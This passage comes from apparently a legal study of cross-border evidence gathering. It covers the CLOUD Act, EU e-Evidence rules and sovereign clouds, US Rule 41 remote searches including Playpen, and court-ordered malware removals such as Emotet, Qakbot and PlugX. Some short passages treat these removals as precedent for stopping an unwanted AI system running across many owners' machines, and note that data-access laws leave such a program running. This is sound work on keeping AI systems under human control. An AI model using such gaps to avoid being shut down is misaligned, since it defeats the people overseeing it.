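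According to a U.S. Department of Justice guide for providers, these orders reach companies only through a designated office in each country. That office is the Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit in Britain and the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs in the United States.

An agreement can cover stored messages, account records and live interception. Orders under it must concern serious crime and name a specific person, account, device or other identifier, which rules out bulk collection. A judge or another independent authority must be able to review them. Interception must be limited in time and is allowed only when a less intrusive method would not produce the same information.

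The Act also forbids the foreign government to target US persons anywhere, or anyone located in the United States. The government also may not target a foreigner to get information about these people. The Act puts no matching limit on American orders, so the foreign government has to negotiate one. Britain negotiated protection for people located on its territory.

These rules make the server's location irrelevant, but investigators now need to know whether the account's owner is an American or lives in the United States. They may not be able to tell if they have only an anonymous account name. The Act requires the foreign government to adopt procedures for avoiding forbidden targets, which can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it.

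Before an agreement can take effect, the US Attorney General must certify, with the Secretary of State's concurrence, that the partner's law robustly protects privacy and civil liberties. No court can review that certification. Congress has 180 days to block the agreement, and the Attorney General must review the certification every five years.

### Britain, Australia and the stalled negotiations

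The British agreement, signed in 2019, took effect in October 2022, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Landmark U.S.-UK Data Access Agreement Enters into Force* announced. Australia signed in December 2021, according to the department's *United States and Australia Enter CLOUD Act Agreement*, and its agreement has been in force since January 2024.

Britain has made heavy use of its agreement, which replaced a slow procedure. Salgado reports that British authorities had sent 20,142 orders to American providers by October 2024, more than 25 a day, and many were for live interception. The United States sent far fewer orders to British providers, as expected given that most large providers are American. Deedman and Propp (2025), in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*, called the arrangement "a game-changer". The figures do not show how many orders were justified.

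A dispute over encryption has strained the agreement. According to reports in early 2025, the Home Office had secretly told Apple to build a way to read encrypted iCloud data. Members of Congress from both parties objected, and some asked the Justice Department to reconsider Britain's eligibility. Under the CLOUD Act, such agreements may not require providers to be able to decrypt data, but Britain had reportedly used a separate domestic power.

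The same issue has now arisen for Canada, which has been negotiating a CLOUD Act agreement since 2022. Its Bill C-22 would let the government require providers to build surveillance capabilities. Salgado, who used to handle government data requests at Google, argues that the bill could prevent Canada from getting the agreement, and senior members of Congress gave the same warning in May 2026. The House of Commons passed the bill in June. On 25 November the Senate proposed amendments, including one on what counts as a systemic vulnerability, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026).

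Other critics do not want Canada to have an agreement at all. *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025), from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argues that the United States does not recognise human rights obligations beyond its own borders, and that Canadians would have no remedy if American police violated their rights. This is a serious objection to American orders for Canadians' data, but section 2713 already lets US courts order American companies to produce data stored in Canada, and refusing an agreement would not stop that.

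The European Union's talks have gone worse. They began in 2019 and resumed in March 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources*. Atlantic Council's *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement* reported that the Trump administration had paused them by March 2026. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) describes the law as "misread and underused". The law has led to only two agreements in eight years, which supports the claim that it is underused.

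### The Budapest Convention and the EU's own orders

Other countries also disregard where data is stored. Article 18 of the Budapest Convention requires each member state to let its authorities order a person in its territory to submit data that the person possesses or controls. The Justice Department points out that the article has no exception for data stored abroad, and argues that section 2713 merely brought American law into line with it.

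The text supports this reading, but it could not have been used against Ireland in the Microsoft case, because Ireland had signed the Convention without ratifying it and so had not accepted Article 18. The article also sets out the powers states must have at home, and does not expressly say that a state where data is stored gives up its right to complain. State practice may be better evidence. The white paper lists France, Ireland, Britain and many other countries as claiming the power to compel production of data stored abroad, though the survey it quotes in support dates from 2012.

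Article 18 also covers providers that offer services in a country without being based there. Authorities can order them to produce subscriber information, such as the customer's name, address and payment method. But such an order is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the country.

The Convention's Second Additional Protocol, opened for signature in 2022, is meant to solve that problem through the host state's agreement. Article 7 lets an authority in one member state send an order for subscriber information directly to a provider in another. If the provider does not comply, the authority has to ask the provider's state to enforce the order. Article 8 sets out a procedure for this, which also covers traffic data (records of when and with whom someone communicated). Neither article covers the contents of messages. States may opt out of Article 7 or require notice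 when a foreign authority uses it.

Under the Protocol, unlike the CLOUD Act, the provider's state has agreed in advance to foreign orders and keeps control over enforcement. Even so, Citizen Lab's *Unspoken Implications* (2026) argues that the Protocol would speed up human rights abuses because it gives a wide range of governments quicker access to personal data.

The EU has gone much further within its own borders. Electronic evidence is relevant in about 85% of criminal investigations in the EU, and in two thirds of those it is held in another country, according to a European Commission study cited in *Navigating Toward an EU-U.S. Agreement on Electronic Evidence* (Propp, 2023). Under the e-Evidence Regulation of 2023, a court in Spain can order a provider established in Ireland to hand over messages, wherever they are stored, without asking an Irish court first. A provider from outside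 the EU that offers services there must appoint a representative in a member state to receive these orders.

A judge has to approve an order for contents, and generally the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. For subscriber information, a prosecutor's approval is enough. When the order seeks contents or traffic data, the issuing authority usually has to notify the state where the provider has its establishment or representative, and that state can refuse on limited grounds. The authority does not have to notify any other state merely because the servers are there. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

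| Law | Who may order whom | Data | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act, section 2713 | US authorities: any covered provider under US jurisdiction | Contents and records | Set in each order | In force since March 2018 |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Each partner's authorities: providers in the other country | Contents, records and live interception, for serious crime | Set under the issuing country's law | Britain since 2022, Australia since 2024 |
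| Budapest Convention, Article 18 | A member state: people in its territory, and providers offering services there | Any stored data from people in the territory; subscriber information from the other providers | Left to national law | In force since 2004 |
| Second Additional Protocol, Article 7 | An authority in one member state: a provider in another | Subscriber information | 30 days, or longer if the order allows | Needs five ratifications; had two at the end of 2024 |
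| Second Additional Protocol, Article 8 | The provider's own state, at another state's request | Subscriber information and traffic data | 45 days to serve the order, then 20 days for subscriber information or 45 for traffic data | As for Article 7 |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | A judge or prosecutor in one member state: a provider established or represented in another | Contents, traffic data and subscriber information | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Applies since 18 August 2026, except in Denmark |

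The deadlines in the Regulation are far shorter than the six to 24 months that mutual legal assistance was taking in 2014. It is uncertain whether authorities will meet them. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) noted that some deadlines for setting up the system had already been missed, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe* warned that police, courts and providers had to learn entirely new procedures.

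### The conflict with European data protection law

Suppose an American court orders Microsoft to produce the mailbox of a German living in Berlin. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order for such data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. A warrant served directly on Microsoft is not based on such an agreement.

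Article 48 still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds. One is an important public interest, but EU or member state law must recognise that interest, so an American prosecutor's need for evidence is not enough. In 2019 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that they could not confirm that a transfer based on a CLOUD Act warrant alone was lawful, except perhaps to protect the life of the person concerned. Microsoft may therefore face a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it obeys the American court, or a contempt ruling if it refuses.

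The Justice Department answers that prosecutors can narrow the request, negotiate or use a treaty, and that an American judge would weigh Germany's interests if they persisted. These safeguards depend on American officials and judges choosing to hold back. An EU-US agreement would give Microsoft much firmer protection. It could supply the international agreement that Article 48 requires and also let Microsoft file the motion to quash.

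The EU's e-Evidence Regulation now creates the same conflict in the other direction, because an order under it may require an American company to hand over messages that US law forbids it to disclose to a foreign government. The company can object within ten days, and a court in the member state that issued the order decides. But the company may not object solely because the data is outside the EU. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *How New E-Evidence Rules Will Affect EU-US Data Transfers* observed that this brings the EU much closer to the American model. European governments can still object that American safeguards are too weak for foreigners, but they can no longer easily object in principle to ordering a company to fetch data from abroad.

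### Sovereign clouds

European governments have also tried to keep sensitive data away from companies that an American court can order to produce it. Storing the data in Europe with an American company does not protect it, because section 2713 applies to data held in Paris just as it does to data held in Virginia. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a senior legal officer at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

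France's SecNumCloud certificate, which its national cybersecurity agency awards, therefore requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. American technology can still qualify if a European company runs it. The French defence company Thales set up a firm called S3NS to offer Google's cloud technology on these terms. The aim of the rules is to keep the data out of any American company's possession, custody or control.

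The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four EU-wide levels of assurance. According to Lebanon 24, an Arabic-language news site summarising a Reuters report, the lowest level would require data to be stored and processed inside the EU, and the strictest would add conditions on a provider's ownership, control and independence from foreign states. If that summary is right, the lowest level would offer almost no protection against American warrants.

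In a cable dated 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act before 19 December. Reuters saw the cable, and Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law* reported its contents. Rubio said SecNumCloud and the proposed EU act could shut American companies out of government and critical infrastructure contracts, and argued that misconceptions about the CLOUD Act were driving both policies. He said American requests go through the Justice Department and the courts, whereas Chinese law makes companies hand over data without effective appeal or due process.

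A French official told Reuters the French standards exist to protect European data from access outside the EU's legal framework. The Commission said it wanted to depend less on foreign companies for critical infrastructure while keeping the market open to international partners.

Rubio is right that the CLOUD Act does not let American officials search European servers freely. They need a court's approval to read messages, and the comparison with China is fair on that point. But the cable also relied on providers' right to challenge orders, which is much weaker for European customers than it sounds. The motion to quash does not cover them because the EU has no agreement with the United States, and the Trump administration paused the talks on one.

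Most EU governments have hesitated to exclude American cloud companies because there are few local alternatives, according to *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026). European ownership also does not guarantee immunity from foreign demands for data. In September 2025 an Ontario judge upheld a Canadian police order for data that OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. A sovereign cloud works best if its operator stays out of foreign markets, but that makes it harder to compete with Microsoft or Google.

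If these schemes succeed, they will partly restore the territorial system. The data will stay in a known place with a provider that only European courts can easily reach, so an American investigator will have to ask a European government for help.

### Orders to disclose and orders to stop

All these laws work only if there is somebody to receive the order. They work well for Google's scattered files, but are little help with a server behind Tor if nobody knows which company rents it out. If the owner keeps the machine in a basement, there may be no hosting company at all. Even if investigators identify a provider, it may be in a state that has no agreement with theirs and will not enforce their order.

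The laws also give authorities power over data but not over programs, so a cloud company could comply with every order made under them and leave a customer's AI system running. Section 2713 covers preserving, backing up and disclosing data, Article 18 covers handing it over, and the e-Evidence Regulation covers handing it over and preserving it. The Stored Communications Act applies to companies that sell storage or computer processing to the public, so it covers many of the cloud companies that rent out hardware for AI. American investigators could order one of them to disclose who rented the machines, how that customer paid and which addresses the customer logged in from. With a warrant, they could probably also get a copy of the customer's stored files, including the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the AI model.

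## Searching computers at unknown locations: US Criminal Rule 41 and its 2016 amendment

When no provider can help, investigators can try to access the computer remotely themselves. They might do this to catch a fraudster whose chain of proxies hides which internet company serves him. In the United States, officers generally need a warrant for such a search, and Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure determines which judges may issue it.

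The federal trial courts are divided into 94 districts, and magistrate judges handle most of the warrant applications in each. Until December 2016, a magistrate judge could normally authorise a search only in her own district. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, a 2016 briefing for Congress, lists four exceptions: property that might leave the district before officers arrived, terrorism investigations, tracking devices installed inside the district, and property in US territories or diplomatic premises. None of these helped officers who did not know which district a computer was in and so could not tell which judge to ask. They faced a domestic version of the problem Spoenle described.

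### How officers search a machine they cannot find

The FBI calls its software for these searches a "network investigative technique". Rachel Bercovitz, in *Law Enforcement Hacking* (2021), describes two ways of getting it onto a suspect's computer. One is to send the suspect a message with a link or attachment. In 2007 the FBI sent a fake Associated Press article to someone it suspected of making bomb threats against a high school in Washington state. When the suspect clicked the link, the software used a flaw in the web browser to get into the computer and report its internet address.

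The other way is to put the software on a website and wait for visitors. The Justice Department gave a sample application for this kind of warrant to the committee that drafts the criminal rules, which included it in the papers for its April meeting (Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules, 2014). In the sample, agents add their own instructions to the ones that a child abuse site on Tor, like any website, sends to visitors' computers to display its pages. When someone logs in, the added instructions make that person's computer send the government its real internet address, host name, operating system type and network adapter's hardware number. Agents can then ask the internet company which customer was using that address, and get an ordinary warrant for the customer's home.

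### The 2013 Texas decision

In early 2013, thieves broke into the email account of a man in southern Texas and used it to get into his bank account. After he secured his email, they set up an address that differed from his by one letter and tried to wire a large sum to a foreign bank. The FBI did not know who the thieves were or where they were, but their last known internet address led to a country in Southeast Asia.

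The FBI asked for a warrant to secretly install software on whatever computer the thieves were using. The software would copy browsing history, emails, photographs and other records. For the next 30 days, it would also track the computer's latitude and longitude and take pictures with its camera. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused the warrant in *In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown* (2013).

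His first reason was territorial. The government argued that the data would count as property in his district because agents would first examine it there. Smith replied that by this logic agents could "roam the world in search of a container of contraband", as long as they did not open it until they had brought it back to his district. In his view the search would take place where the computer was. (Judge Rueter later accepted a similar argument to the government's in the Google case, but there Google was to collect the data, not the FBI.)

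None of the exceptions applied either. Smith thought the software might qualify as a tracking device, since it would record the computer's position. But the FBI had not shown that it would install the software in his district, and the computer "could be anywhere on the planet".

His second reason was the Fourth Amendment, which requires a warrant to describe the place to be searched "particularly". The FBI had not explained how it would make sure the software reached the right computer. The thieves might be routing their traffic through an innocent person's machine or using a library computer. Other people might have access to the lookalike email account.

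The third reason concerned the camera. Smith's appeals court allowed video surveillance only if the government showed that other methods had failed or would probably fail, and that it would limit what it recorded. An FBI agent swore that other methods were unlikely to work. But in applying for an order against the email provider, the same agent had sworn that the provider's records would probably reveal the users' "identities and whereabouts". Smith wrote that the government could not have it both ways. The FBI had not yet seen those records when it claimed that other methods were unlikely to work.

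Orin Kerr, a law professor, disagreed with Smith's first two reasons. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fascinating New Case on Legal Standards for Searching a Remote Computer*, he argued that a remote search can happen in two places. If agents copy a hard drive in one district and read the copy in another, they have conducted a search in both. Most courts treat wiretaps similarly, so a judge can approve one either where the phone is or where the agents listen. Kerr knew of no case that applied this reasoning to Rule 41. But he thought Smith should have issued the warrant, because the computer was probably abroad, where American agents do not need one. The warrant would then have needed to cover only the reading of the data in Texas.

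That argument depends on the computer being abroad or in Smith's district. If the computer had been in Ohio, the agents would have needed a warrant to search it, and Smith could not have issued one unless the wiretap rule applied.

On the second point, Kerr relied on *Dalia v. United States* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that a warrant for a hidden microphone need not specify how agents will plant it. But the agents in *Dalia* knew which office they wanted to bug, whereas Smith worried that the FBI would enter the wrong computer. Smith did not rule out such warrants, and said there might be good reason to update the rule's territorial limits.

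### How the amendment came about

Five months later, on 18 September 2013, the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) took up that suggestion and proposed an amendment in a letter to Judge Reena Raggi, who chaired the advisory committee and later dissented in the Microsoft case. The proposal allowed a magistrate judge in any district where "activities related to a crime may have occurred" to issue a warrant for remote access to data inside or outside that district, and it set no further condition.

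The department's best argument was that agents might have probable cause and be able to describe a hidden computer exactly, but still have no judge they could ask for a warrant. The Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, agreed that agents could not get a warrant even by applying in all 94 districts, because they could not show that the computer was in any of them.

The department also wanted to investigate botnets, which are groups of computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely. A large botnet may have machines in every district, and the department said coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants would be impossible in practice.

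At the committee's April 2014 meeting, the department added a third situation, in which agents searching an office discover that some of its records are on a server in another district. According to the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules' *Minutes* (2014), officials argued that a suspect could delete the records before agents found a second judge.

Kerr, who had recently joined the committee, had proposed a narrower text. The minutes do not name the members who spoke, but one of them argued that the draft was far broader than the reasons for it. He accepted the case for a rule on hidden computers. For botnets, he doubted that agents needed a warrant, since they might be collecting very little information from the victims' machines. In the third situation, he said, agents who learn of a warehouse in another district normally get a second warrant there, and he saw no reason to treat servers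 differently. He also warned that the draft would allow remote access in every kind of case, whatever the department intended.

The committee then discussed whether the government should have to show that it did not know where the computer was. One member suggested limiting the rule to cases where "the location cannot reasonably be ascertained". The department objected that defendants might then litigate how much the government knew or could have found out. It preferred a test based on the technology the suspect was using.

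The text published for public comment in August 2014 left out the third situation and limited the rule to hidden computers and botnets. The Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress on 28 April 2016. Under the rule-making procedure, it would take effect unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block it, but Congress did not pass them, and the amendment took effect on 1 December 2016.

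### The objections

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) opposed the amendment. The most common objection was that it would weaken Fourth Amendment privacy protections. The ACLU pointed out that if agents put software on a website, they would search the computers of people they could not identify, including some they had no good reason to suspect. For example, a journalist or researcher might visit a criminal site, or someone who received a link from the FBI might forward it to a friend.

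The government and the committee replied that the amendment changed only venue, meaning which judge could consider an application. Agents would still have to show probable cause and describe what they wanted to search, and courts could decide what the Fourth Amendment required in each case. CDT was not satisfied, because the new rule expressly provided for warrants to search computers in concealed locations, and it was doubtful whether such warrants were constitutional.

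The venue argument is correct but understates the change. Raggi told the committee that without an amendment, the government would have no way to get a warrant for a hidden computer. If so, the amendment decided whether any judge could approve such a search, not just which one.

CDT also thought Congress should make this decision. Some committee members agreed, and one wanted a statute with detailed safeguards, like the Wiretap Act. Sara Sun Beale, the committee's reporter, answered that Rule 41 already had exceptions to its territorial limit, so adding one more would not be a substantive change. But Bercovitz notes that Congress had put each of the earlier exceptions into a statute, which makes them a weak precedent for a change made by rule alone.

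Critics also feared that the government would choose friendly judges. David O'Neil, a senior Justice Department official, replied that the Stored Communications Act already let a judge in one district issue a warrant for data in another, and that he knew of no complaints. The ACLU warned that the software might damage computers or spread to other people's machines. The department accepted that the concern was legitimate but said the rules committee was not the place to deal with it.

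eWeek's *Google Objects to DOJ Proposal to Amend Rule on Search Warrants* reported Google's warning that judges would be authorising searches of computers anywhere in the world, which raised "monumental and highly complex constitutional, legal and geopolitical concerns".

### What the amended rule requires

Under Rule 41(b)(6), the judge must have authority in a district where activities related to the crime may have occurred. This connection is easy to show if the victim is known. In the Texas case, the thieves had broken into a bank account in Smith's district, so he could have considered the application under the amended rule. The warrant may allow officers to use remote access to search storage media and to seize or copy data, inside or outside the district. The rule does not mention deleting software or stopping a program, although the Justice Department has used the rule to remove malware.

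One of two further conditions must apply. Under paragraph (A), the district where the media or data is located must have "been concealed through technological means". The rule does not require the suspect to have hidden the location in order to commit the crime, so ordinary use of Tor or a virtual private network may meet this condition. Officers still need probable cause for the search itself.

Paragraph (B) is for botnets and similar attacks. The investigation must concern a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of the federal criminal code, which punishes damaging computers, for example with malicious software. The computers to be searched must have been damaged without authorisation and must be in five or more districts, but their locations do not have to be hidden. These computers generally belong to the criminal's victims, so officers can search the machines of people who have done nothing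 wrong.

The amendment also changed the notice requirement. In a physical search, officers must give the person a copy of the warrant and a receipt, or leave them at the place. After a remote search, they need only make "reasonable efforts" to serve these documents on the person whose property they searched or who possessed the data they took. They may serve them electronically if the method is reasonably likely to reach that person.

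Opponents argued that this notice requirement was weaker than the one for a physical search, and that someone who had used a café's wireless network might never find out about the search. The committee replied that the older rule did not guarantee actual notice either. Officers may delay notice only if a statute allows it, but the delay can be long. The sample application asked to postpone notice until 30 days after agents had identified the computer's user, so they would never have to give notice if they never identified the user.

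### Districts are not countries

The amended rule lets a judge authorise searches outside her district, but it does not mention searches in other countries. The Justice Department said in its 2013 letter that the proposal did not "purport to authorize" searches of computers abroad. If a hidden computer turned out to be in another country, the warrant would have no effect there. The department thought the warrant would still help to show that the search had been reasonable.

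That mattered mainly for American suspects. In *Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen when American agents searched his homes in Mexico. Lower courts have held that searches of Americans abroad must be reasonable but do not require a warrant. A remote search of a foreigner's computer in another country may therefore raise no problem under the US Constitution, even if that country regards it as an intrusion.

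Many hidden computers are probably abroad. According to Bercovitz, only about 26% of the people who connected directly to Tor on an average day in 2020 did so from the United States. In an earlier case, a magistrate judge in Colorado approved a remote search to identify someone who was threatening to bomb universities and airports, and the software returned two addresses that suggested he was in Tehran.

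The rule does not require agents to work out which country a computer is probably in, to tell that country about the search, or to stop if they discover that the computer is abroad. It solves the problem of not knowing which American judge to ask, but does nothing to obtain another state's consent. (Whether such searches break international law is a separate question.)

### Data that nobody has hidden

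Paragraph (A) fits only one cause of loss of location, deliberate concealment. Someone who uses Tor has concealed a computer's location by technological means. But when Google's network splits a document and moves the pieces between countries, nobody is trying to hide them. A prosecutor could argue that the network conceals the location in effect, since the rule does not specify who must do the concealing or why.

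That argument seems weak, because "concealed" normally implies hiding. The drafting history also counts against it. In 2014 one committee member suggested the wording "the location cannot reasonably be ascertained", which would have covered scattered data. The department resisted that test and got one that requires concealment through technology. This is easier to meet for a computer behind Tor, but it may exclude data in an ordinary cloud service.

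The gap matters little for data held by a provider such as Google, because a court can order the company to produce it. It could matter much more if a foreign hosting company moves a customer's files between data centres and will not cooperate with American investigators, who might then be unable to use either a production order or paragraph (A).

### The Playpen operation

The largest test of this kind of warrant came before the amendment took effect. In early 2015 the FBI seized the server hosting Playpen, a child abuse site on Tor, and kept the site running from a government facility in the Eastern District of Virginia. On 20 February a magistrate judge there issued a warrant to use the same method as the sample application to search the computer of anyone who logged in. According to a transcript of a later court hearing, the FBI searched more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries.

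A single warrant from a judge whose authority normally covered only her district had led to searches in most of the world's countries. The FBI could not have known in advance where the computers were, but because the site was on Tor, it had every reason to expect that many would be abroad.

The FBI used the addresses it collected to get warrants for suspects' homes, and prosecutors charged many of them. Defendants asked courts to suppress the evidence, arguing that the magistrate judge had no power to authorise searches outside her district. Some also objected to the FBI running the site. In *United States v. Perdue* (2017), Judge Sidney Fitzwater in Texas refused to suppress the evidence against one defendant or to dismiss the charges.

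By 2019 ten federal appeals courts had considered the Playpen warrant, and all of them let prosecutors use the evidence. They relied on the good-faith exception, which allows evidence from an invalid warrant if officers reasonably believed the warrant was valid. Courts exclude evidence mainly to deter police misconduct, and the appeals courts saw none to deter here because the agents had described their plan to a judge and she had approved it.

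The weak point in this reasoning is that the Justice Department already knew of the problem. In its 2013 letter, the Department told the rules committee that a judge had refused a remote search on territorial grounds, and it was still asking for an amendment when the FBI applied for the Playpen warrant. But other magistrate judges had approved similar warrants, and several trial courts later held that the Playpen warrant was valid even under the old rule. With judges divided, it is hard to say that the agents should have known the warrant was invalid.

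Critics of the amendment had predicted that the good-faith exception would let courts avoid the constitutional questions, and the Playpen cases partly proved them right. A court that finds good faith can admit the evidence without deciding whether the warrant was lawful, which leaves the government little reason to change its methods.

### Where does a remote search take place?

The trial courts disagreed about where the Playpen searches had happened. Many held that each search took place at the suspect's computer, so the warrant exceeded the old rule for suspects outside the Virginia district.

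Other courts accepted the government's comparison with a tracking device. Under the old rule, officers could attach a tracker to a car in their own district and follow it into another. The government argued that it had installed the software on the Playpen server in Virginia, and that each visitor had come to Virginia to collect it. In Operation Torpedo, a similar investigation in 2012, a court in Nebraska reasoned that a defendant's computer had "in essence travelled" into the state by communicating with a website there.

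The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, rejected this comparison in a brief for one of the Playpen appeals. EFF (2017) argued that the government had installed the software where the suspects' computers were and had not tracked anyone's movement. This is the better view, because the software ran and collected the information on the suspect's computer, which never left his home. Judge Smith had rejected the tracking-device exception in 2013 for much the same reason.

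The government's theory could also help foreigners challenge its searches. If the search of a computer in Denmark took place in Virginia, its Danish owner could argue that American agents had searched him inside the United States and that the Fourth Amendment protected him. He would probably have no such claim if the search took place in Denmark. Bercovitz objects that a foreigner's rights should not depend on which theory a court chooses. She proposes that Congress define the location of a remote search by both the device and the investigating officer, and she favours extending the Fourth Amendment to foreigners in these cases.

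Since the amendment, the government has had less need for the tracking-device argument. Bercovitz examined two unsealed warrants from 2017. In one, agents in western New York wanted to identify a suspect in a stalking and computer crime case, and the warrant covered part of any computer that opened certain email accounts. The other covered the accounts that a seller of bomb threats held on AlphaBay, a criminal marketplace on Tor. Both warrants defined the place to be searched by what the agents wanted to search, without claiming that it was in the judge's district.

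Some doubt remains about whether the amendment is valid. The Federal Magistrates Act gives magistrate judges powers in their own district, in other places where their court may sit, and "elsewhere as authorized by law". Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, argued in 2015 that a rule of procedure is not a "law" in this sense, because other parts of the Act distinguish between laws and rules. On that reading, only Congress can let magistrate judges authorise searches outside their districts. The Ninth Circuit and the Second Circuit mentioned the problem in 2018 and 2019 without resolving it.

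The answer may depend on the Rules Enabling Act, under which new procedural rules override earlier laws that conflict with them but may not change anyone's substantive rights. If Rule 41(b)(6) only concerns venue, as the Justice Department told the committee, it should prevail over the Magistrates Act's limits. The government can also avoid the issue by applying to a district judge, to whom those limits do not apply. But a district judge's warrant would have no more effect in another country than a magistrate judge's.

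## Court-ordered deletion of software on other people's computers

The Justice Department has used the botnet paragraph of Rule 41 to delete malware from thousands of computers whose owners mostly did not know about the infection. These removals are the closest precedent for stopping any unwanted program, including an AI system, on machines spread across many owners and countries.

### How a removal works

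A botnet depends on regular contact between the infected machines and the servers that control them. In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, FBI agent Blair Newman (2021) described a typical botnet, Emotet, which spread through email and let criminals install ransomware or password-stealing programs. About every fifteen minutes, an infected computer tried to contact dozens of servers on a list inside the malware. Most of those servers were hacked machines belonging to other people, and they passed messages to and from servers that the criminals rented.

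Police begin by taking over a control server, either by seizing it under local law or by taking control of the domain name or IP address that the infected machines contact. The second method can be very cheap. In September 2023, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security company Sekoia paid $7 for the IP address of an abandoned server that had controlled one version of PlugX, a spying program. They reported in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) that infected computers were soon sending that address about a thousand requests a second.

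Security researchers call this redirection "sinkholing". It cuts the criminals off but leaves the malware in place. To remove the malware, the new server has to imitate the criminals' server. It can send a delete command already built into the malware, or a new file that the malware will download and run. Police then try to notify the computers' owners, using the internet addresses the server recorded.

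### Four operations

In the Emotet operation, which began in January 2021, foreign police replaced a file on a control server in their own country. Infected machines downloaded the replacement as a routine update. The new file gave the malware new encryption keys and a new list of servers, all controlled by police, so the criminals could no longer reach it. Newman's affidavit does not mention deletion, but analysts at the security company Malwarebytes found that the file would also uninstall Emotet that April.

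Foreign police had identified about 1.6 million computers with signs of infection since April 2020. More than 45,000 of them appeared to be in the United States and still infected, but only about 2,000 American machines had received the file by 19 February, because a machine had to be switched on and contact the right server to get it. The FBI had already obtained three warrants, and Newman was applying for a fourth under the botnet paragraph. He pointed out that foreign police, not the FBI, had replaced the file, but he wanted the warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court treated the operation as a joint venture.

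In the Exchange operation of April 2021, the FBI acted directly on hacked mail servers, without using a control server. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to the Chinese state had broken into the servers, which ran Microsoft's Exchange software, and left web shells on them, small files that let an intruder control a server through a web address. The prosecutors Jennifer Lowery and Mark McIntyre (2021) released the warrant papers with their *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents*. The warrant allowed FBI agents to open each web shell, enter its password, copy the file as evidence and order the server to delete it. The number of servers is redacted in the published papers, but the Justice Department spoke of hundreds. The warrant did not let agents repair the flaws that had let the hackers in.

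The August 2023 operation against Qakbot was much larger. The Justice Department counted more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. With a warrant from a federal court in Los Angeles, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers and used them to make infected machines download an uninstaller. The uninstaller removed Qakbot but, as techyes reported, left any other malware on the computers.

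To remove PlugX, officers used the malware's own delete command. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* warrant, from December 2024, the command removed the files PlugX had created and the settings that started it with Windows, then stopped the program and deleted it. The FBI used nine successive warrants to clean about 4,258 American computers and networks between August 2024 and January 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

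### What happened to machines abroad

The American warrants covered machines in the United States. Officers dealt with the rest in quite different ways.

| Operation | Scale | US legal basis | What officers removed or changed | Machines outside the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, 2021 | About 1.6 million machines worldwide; about 2,000 in the US had the police file by 19 February | Rule 41 warrants, North Carolina | Encryption keys and server list | Could download the same file |
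| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of US servers | Rule 41 warrant, Texas | Web shells | Outside the operation |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Over 700,000 machines worldwide, including over 200,000 in the US | Warrant, California | Qakbot itself | Also received the uninstaller |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US machines and networks | Rule 41 warrants, Pennsylvania | PlugX itself, but not copies on USB drives | Cleaned only if the state chose to take part |

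In the Exchange case, agents had a list of individual servers and could leave out the foreign ones. The warrant papers mention at least 60,000 affected Microsoft customers worldwide, so the FBI left most of the problem to other governments, but it reserved the right to share what it learned with them.

The Emotet file, by contrast, was available to any infected machine that requested an update. The United States approved its delivery to American machines through the warrants, but Newman's papers mention no similar approval from other states. In the Qakbot case, the Justice Department openly said that the FBI's servers had sent instructions to computers in the United States and elsewhere. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain, Romania and Latvia took part in that operation, so they may well have agreed to the removal on their own territory, but they could not consent for any other country.

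Police can argue that they never entered the foreign machines, because the machines contacted them. The US government made a similar argument in the Playpen cases, and it has the same weakness here, because the police file runs on the owner's computer and changes its contents. A stronger, practical argument is that few governments would want the malware to stay on computers in their territory.

Sekoia could also have cleaned PlugX from every machine that contacted its server. Aimé and Meslay found that the same single reply would make any infected computer delete the malware. In six months they had seen 2.5 million internet addresses in more than 170 countries. But The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* recounts that the company was worried about acting without legal authority. It offered governments what it called "sovereign disinfection",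 in which each state decided whether to have the machines on its territory cleaned.

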